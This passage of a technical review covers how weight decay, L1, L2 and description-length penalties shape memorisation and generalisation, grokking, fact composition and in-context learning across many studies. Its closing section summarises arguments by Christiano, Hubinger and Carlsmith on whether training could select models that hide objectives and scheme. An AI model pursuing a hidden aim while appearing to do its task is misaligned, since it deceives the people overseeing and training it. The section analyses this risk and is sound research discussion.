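### Exact solutions that weight decay abandons

One can also compare measures by starting with a perfect network and seeing which penalty leaves it unchanged, rather than by asking which measure falls as a network generalises. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) does this for six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For each language, it uses a small recurrent network (one that feeds its activations back into itself) that reads a string symbol by symbol and predicts the next one. The network's predictions match the true probabilities.

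The description-length penalty counts the bits needed to write down the network's units, connections and weights, with each weight stored as a fraction. The weight 0.02234 is smaller than 1/10 but has a longer code, because as a fraction it is 1,117/50,000. The penalty therefore counts information stored in a weight's precise digits, which L1 and L2 penalties ignore.

A genetic algorithm started from the perfect networks, made random changes and kept those that improved the penalised score. The table shows how far the resulting networks' test loss exceeded the best possible value when the search could change only weights and biases.

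| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| The same, then equally many c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Nested sums | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| Toy English | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

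The penalties gave nearly the same results on the two simplest languages. On the last three, the networks trained under L1 and L2 fitted the training strings better than the true rule but the test strings worse, so they had begun to memorise.

When the search could also change the architecture, the L2 networks ended between 1.4% and 21.3% above the best possible loss, while the description-length networks ended at most 2% above it. However, the description-length penalty did not always preserve an exact solution. It shortened the toy English network from 870 bits to 414, and the shorter network assigned zero probability to at least one valid continuation.

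Abudy and colleagues also trained three of the perfect networks by gradient descent. L1 and L2 penalties both made the test loss worse, and training without a penalty did the least damage. They conclude that the exact solutions are not even local minima under the standard penalties. For L2 this is almost guaranteed, because the penalty's slope is zero only when every weight is zero. At any other point where the loss itself is flat, weight decay moves the weights at least slightly. The training loss also got worse in five of the six penalised runs, which suggests that the penalty was too strong, not that the networks had started to memorise. Abudy and colleagues report only one penalty strength for these runs.

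The description-length penalty has an advantage here because it changes in jumps. Nudging a weight away from 1/10 makes its code much longer, so small changes rarely improve the objective. The same jumps make the penalty useless for gradient descent. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, plotted the three penalties around an optimal network and found that L1 and L2 were smooth but description length was highly irregular. The genetic search used instead ran on 252 processor cores for up to two days per network, even though these networks take fewer than a thousand bits to describe.

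### One kind of simplicity or several

There are two ways to interpret these results. Simplicity may be a single property that norm, sparsity, rank and compressed size all roughly measure. Or each penalty may favour solutions that are simple by its own measure, in which case a network generalises only if the right rule happens to be simple by that measure.

Modular addition can hardly show whether parameter norm or some other kind of simplicity is the right measure, because the rotation rule is simple in several ways. With five frequencies, the rule needs only about ten of the 128 dimensions that Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses for each number, and it produces large logits from small weights. Penalising either the number of dimensions or the size of the weights therefore favours the rule. The number of linear pieces, the compressed size and the learning coefficient all fall on such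 tasks, but this is consistent with both explanations.

The sparse lists and low-rank tables support the second reading over the first. The L2 penalty fails on a sparse list where L1 succeeds, and L1 fails on a low-rank table where the nuclear norm succeeds. L1 also does not determine the solution to Musat's two-weight addition, while L2 does. Parity supports the second reading too, because weight decay did not help the two-layer networks of Mingard and colleagues with parities of six or seven bits, which have small circuits but long formulas. The formal languages add evidence from nonlinear networks, though with only one random seed for each setting.

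This evidence is narrow. The sparse and low-rank problems are linear and have known answers, and nobody traced circuits in the formal-language networks. Depth also complicates the second reading because it turns weight decay into a penalty that favors sparse or low-rank solutions. The L2 norm may therefore track several kinds of simplicity in a deep network that it does not track in a shallow one.

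Comparing the critical dataset size under different penalties would be a sharper test. Varma and colleagues' argument works for penalties other than L2, but each penalty assigns its own values to the memorized list and the rule. If the penalties all measure the same kind of simplicity, networks retrained on fewer and fewer examples should lose the rule at about the same dataset size under L1, L2 and nuclear-norm penalties. If they measure different kinds, the sizes should differ, and the networks may also settle on different numbers of frequencies.

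## How far the account reaches beyond small models

Each circuit in a language model helps with only some of the text, so Varma and colleagues' comparison of circuits doesn't apply directly. They still expect circuits in larger models to differ in efficiency and in how fast they develop.

### What carries over

Weight decay still limits every circuit, but a circuit's final strength now depends on how much it lowers the average loss as well as on its norm. Suppose a circuit for a rare fact raises the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.99, but only for one token in a million. A grammar circuit raises it from 0.5 to 0.51, but for one token in a hundred. The grammar circuit lowers the average loss about 290 times as much, so it could be worth keeping even if its squared norm were 290 times as large.

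In larger models, if two circuits raise the same logits on the same tokens, weight decay should still favour the one that does so with smaller weights. But this applies to each task separately, so the account no longer predicts a single critical dataset size or a single late jump in performance for the whole model.

The addition network sees the same 3,830 pairs at every step, while a language model reads most of its text only once or a few times. Each new batch therefore works almost like a test, because memorising one passage doesn't help with the next. The loss itself then favours learning a rule over memorising, which it could not do in modular addition. Memorising helps only with text that recurs, such as well-known facts and famous quotations.

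Most of a large language model's training text would not fit in its weights. *How much do language models memorize?* gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. The addition network, by contrast, had enough capacity to store its training list about seven times.

### When the data outgrow the network

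The same paper tested what happens as text outgrows a network's capacity. The researchers trained small transformers on different numbers of 64-token passages from the web, with all duplicates removed. The loss on held-out text began to fall only when the passages contained more information than the network could hold, at roughly 100,000 passages, depending on the network's size. A network trained on a very small dataset could complete any training passage from its first 32 tokens. One trained on the largest dataset completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, so its successes came from generalisation.

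This is the closest parallel in ordinary text to a critical dataset size, but the cause seems to be limited capacity rather than a difference in norm between circuits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* contains similar evidence from modular division. For several primes, the smallest networks that reached near-perfect accuracy had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to store the training answers.

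The text experiment was also far from normal pretraining. It ran for a million steps of 2,048 passages each, so a network trained on 100,000 passages saw each one about 20,000 times. A real language model has far too little capacity to store all its training text, but a phrase or fact that recurs often may still take little capacity to store. If memorising and generalising circuits compete in such a model, they probably do so separately for each skill. This is an extrapolation, and the closest experiments use synthetic data.

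### Combining facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts. The main experiment used 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts linking it to other entities. The network also saw facts that follow from two others, as "Barack's wife was born in 1964" follows from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". It had to give the final answer without writing down the intermediate step.

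When the training data had 7.2 combined facts for each single fact, training accuracy passed 99% at around step 14,000. Accuracy on unseen combinations had reached at most 9.2% by then, and became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps.

The researchers traced the circuit by swapping in activations from slightly different questions. In the finished network, it works as follows:

1. Layers up to the fifth look up the first fact and store its answer, "Michelle".
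2. Meanwhile, the position of the second relation, "born in", carries that relation forward unchanged.
3. The layers above the fifth look up the second fact, "Michelle, born in", and produce "1964".

When the network had only memorised its training data, its middle layers already contained "Michelle", but that information had very little influence on the answer. Its influence grew greatly as the network generalised. Wang, Yue and colleagues infer that the network at first mostly linked whole questions to answers, and formed the second lookup later.

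They explain the change by circuit efficiency, using the number of stored facts as a proxy for complexity. About 38,000 single facts took part in combinations. At a ratio of 7.2 combined facts to each single fact, a memorising circuit has to store about 312,000 facts in total. The generalising circuit needs at most 76,000, which is one copy of each single fact for the first lookup and one for the second. At a ratio of 18, the memorising circuit has to store 722,000 facts, while the generalising circuit still needs at most 76,000. At that ratio, the network reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

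Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not change how many epochs the network needed. Wang, Yue and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, rather than its size as such. This modifies the idea of a critical dataset size but does not refute the reasoning behind it. Here, unlike in modular addition, the circuit that applies the rule must store facts, so adding entities makes both circuits proportionally more complex.

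The evidence for efficiency is still indirect, because nobody compared the circuits' norms at equal logits. The proxy also can't produce a crossing point. Each combined fact requires at most one extra copy of a single fact, so by this count the rule never needs more stored facts than the list, even for a handful of examples. A crossing point would have to come from the fixed overhead of the lookup machinery, which the count omits.

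Because every entity has 20 facts, raising the ratio also raises the share of all possible combinations used in training, from about 38% at a ratio of 7.2 to about 95% at a ratio of 18. The experiments therefore don't show which of the two sets the speed of generalisation. Stronger weight decay did speed up generalisation, but the two-phase theory predicts this whether or not the efficiency count is right.

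### A cheap circuit may generalise less

The network had also learned another 2,000 facts that never appeared in combinations during training. It could not combine these facts, even after 2 million steps, because the circuit's second lookup uses its own copies of facts in the upper layers. No training example used such copies of these 2,000 facts, so making them would have added to the weights without lowering the loss.

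The simplest circuit that fits the training data can generalise less widely than a slightly more complex one. Wang, Yue and colleagues reduced this problem by making layers share weights, so that the upper layers could use facts stored in lower ones.

The network did better at comparing facts. It learned attributes such as the ages of 1,000 entities and had to pick the older of two. It again generalised long after fitting its training data, but this time it also succeeded with entities it had never seen in a comparison. Its circuit looks up both values in parallel in the lower layers and compares them in the higher ones, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

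Later work on combining facts reaches similar conclusions. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), which also uses invented data, describes a requirement for a "query-level match" and suggests this is why knowledge from one-step questions transfers poorly to multi-step ones. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) adds that language models need lots of training data to learn this kind of reasoning.

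Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, applied the idea to questions based on Wikipedia. Real text contains few combined facts relative to single facts, so they added synthetic data to raise the ratio. Even false facts could help, which fits the view that the network needs practice in combining facts, whether or not they are true. But because the method changes the data to make generalisation more likely, it doesn't show that ordinary pretraining reaches the necessary ratio.

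### A general strategy that fades

Language models can also use examples in their prompt to do a new task without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is a general strategy that can compete with answers stored in the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and one unlabelled image, and three of the labelled images showed the same character as the unlabelled one. Each character always had the same label, so the network could either copy the label from the input or recall it from its weights.

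To test whether the model was copying the labels, the researchers replaced them with 0 and 1, assigned afresh for each input, so that only copying could work. The ability to copy emerged and then faded over tens of millions of steps, the reverse of the order in grokking, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, too early to show the decline.

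Singh, Chan and colleagues found that copying no longer faded on the timescales they tested when they used an L2 penalty of suitable strength. They think this suggests that copying needs a smaller norm than stored answers do. Varma and colleagues had the same idea, and suggested that weight decay favours the induction mechanism once the dataset is large enough.

Other results fit the account, though the two norms were not measured in any of them. With the total number of images fixed at 256,000, copying lasted longer with 12,800 characters than with 1,600. A network that stores labels needs one for each character, so it must store eight times as many in the first case. Weight decay on the attention layers alone did not prevent the decline in copying, but weight decay on the feed-forward layers or the image encoder did reduce it. Earlier research suggests that transformers store facts in their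 feed-forward layers. However, weight decay on those layers alone would penalise storage more than copying, so it would favour copying even if copying had the larger total norm.

### Strategies that share a circuit

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced the change in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Copying gave way to a hybrid strategy in which the network recalled the unlabelled image's label from its weights, but could produce that label only if it also appeared in the input.

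The two strategies share most of their second layer, where heads attend to a label and copy it to the output. But the first-layer heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. When the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier snapshots with that of the finished network, the snapshots behaved almost as before, except those from the very start of training. The earlier strategy could not emerge quickly by itself and depended on the slow growth of the one that later replaced it.

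Shared weights therefore complicate the comparison of norms here, as they do in modular addition. Competition between the strategies also can't be the full explanation if one helps the other form.

The experiment also suggests why copying gave way to stored knowledge. The matching image in the input was normally a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers used the identical drawing, copying persisted. An imperfect match probably leaves some loss that stored knowledge can remove, so the two strategies differed in how well they fitted the data as well as in complexity.

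### Predicting the winner from loss and complexity

A theory for language models has to cover strategies that differ in how well they fit the data. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) propose one in which the strategy a network learns depends on a tradeoff between lower loss and greater complexity. In one of their three tasks, a transformer predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the colours drawn so far. All training sequences come from a fixed set of D urns. A memorising strategy infers which of these urns the balls came from. A generalising strategy uses only the colours drawn so far, so it also works for new urns. If there are 8 colours and three of the first four balls are red, the generalising strategy gives red a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 8), or one third, on the next draw.

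The memorising strategy has the lower loss on the training urns but a longer description, because it includes the contents of every urn. According to the theory, the balance between them after N training steps is

log(odds of memorising) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is the memorising strategy's advantage in average loss. The researchers estimated K_M and K_G, the description lengths of the two strategies, by compressing the code and data for each. They fitted α, β and γ to the transformer's behaviour. The predicted output is an average of the two strategies' predictions, weighted by these odds.

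Early in training N is small, so the network uses the simpler strategy. Later, the advantage of memorising in loss (ΔL) outweighs its extra complexity, and the network switches to memorising. With α = 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time until the switch. More urns increase that term and also reduce ΔL, so the switch should come disproportionately later, as it did in the experiments.

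Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers to snapshots from 11 training runs, then compared the predictions with the transformer's outputs, including under conditions not used for the fit. Over 72 sets of conditions, the predictions explained on average 97% of the variance on a regression task, agreed with the network 92% of the time on a classification task, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 on the urns.

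These are the best quantitative predictions so far of which strategy a network will use, but they don't test parameter norm. The complexities are those of idealised programs, and nobody looked for the corresponding circuits. The theory assumes a preference for short descriptions, although it fit worse without that assumption. Networks with wider feed-forward layers also memorised more, and the theory could match this only with a smaller β, which means a weaker preference for simplicity. If that trend continued, large language models would have little preference for simplicity, but the experiments had only two serious candidate strategies, whereas a language model has many.

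### Delayed generalisation in pretraining

Two groups have looked for late generalisation in language models. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten snapshots of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model trained in roughly one pass over its text. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low, then matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, coding and two kinds of question answering. The model typically improved on the questions after its loss on the matching passages had levelled off. The delay varied between groups and was longer for passages learned later, so overall performance showed no single jump.

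OLMoE's layers contain several alternative subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. After the loss on a passage levelled off, its route through the experts became more similar to those of other passages. One would expect this if shared circuits replaced separate ones, but similar routing doesn't show that the circuits became smaller or needed less weight.

The delay is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because the model reads most passages only once, its loss on a passage can be low before it has seen that passage. Low loss on unseen text is evidence of generalisation by the usual definition. Li and colleagues also grouped the benchmark questions by the step at which the answers became reliably correct, so the grouping partly produces the sharp rise in accuracy within each group.

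In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add that the snapshots needed fine-tuning before the benchmark tests, so pretraining alone may not explain the gains. Their own study avoids this problem by testing grammar directly. A model passes a test item if it gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. For each pair, the researchers found the short phrase containing the contrast and checked whether it appeared word for word in the training text.

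The experiment used models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, trained for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens. On five of the six grammatical tests that met the study's criteria, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on pairs containing a phrase from the training text before it did so on the other pairs. In at least two of three training runs for each of these five tests, the delay was longer than random divisions of the pairs would explain. The sixth test showed no delay.

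Memorised phrases are one explanation, but phrases that occur in the training text also tend to contain more common words, which a model may learn to handle sooner. The random divisions don't control for this. The experiment also counted a phrase as seen if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had reached 80%. It therefore shows that the timing differed between familiar and unfamiliar phrases, but not that a more efficient circuit replaced a memorising one. Neither study attempted a direct test, which would measure the norms of two circuits for the same grammatical contrast at equal logits.

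### Hidden objectives

Some researchers have applied similar reasoning to a model's aims. In 2018 Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a hidden objective. One reason to doubt it is that a system with another aim must also work out that doing the task serves that aim, and a smaller circuit could skip this step. Evan Hubinger argued in 2019 that the smallest circuit could still be deceptive for some tasks.

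A different argument is that many hidden aims would lead a model to perform well in training, so training could select a very simple one. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith objects that such arguments are often vague about what simplicity means. It might mean the length of an equivalent program or the number of parameters the network uses. Carlsmith focuses on parameters because the network can use any spare ones for other work.

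The saving looks tiny, however. Carlsmith estimates that a concept such as honesty takes at most a million of a model's trillion parameters, and a scheming model would need the concept anyway. A simpler goal might then save about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. These figures are guesses based on rough assumptions, not measurements of trained networks.
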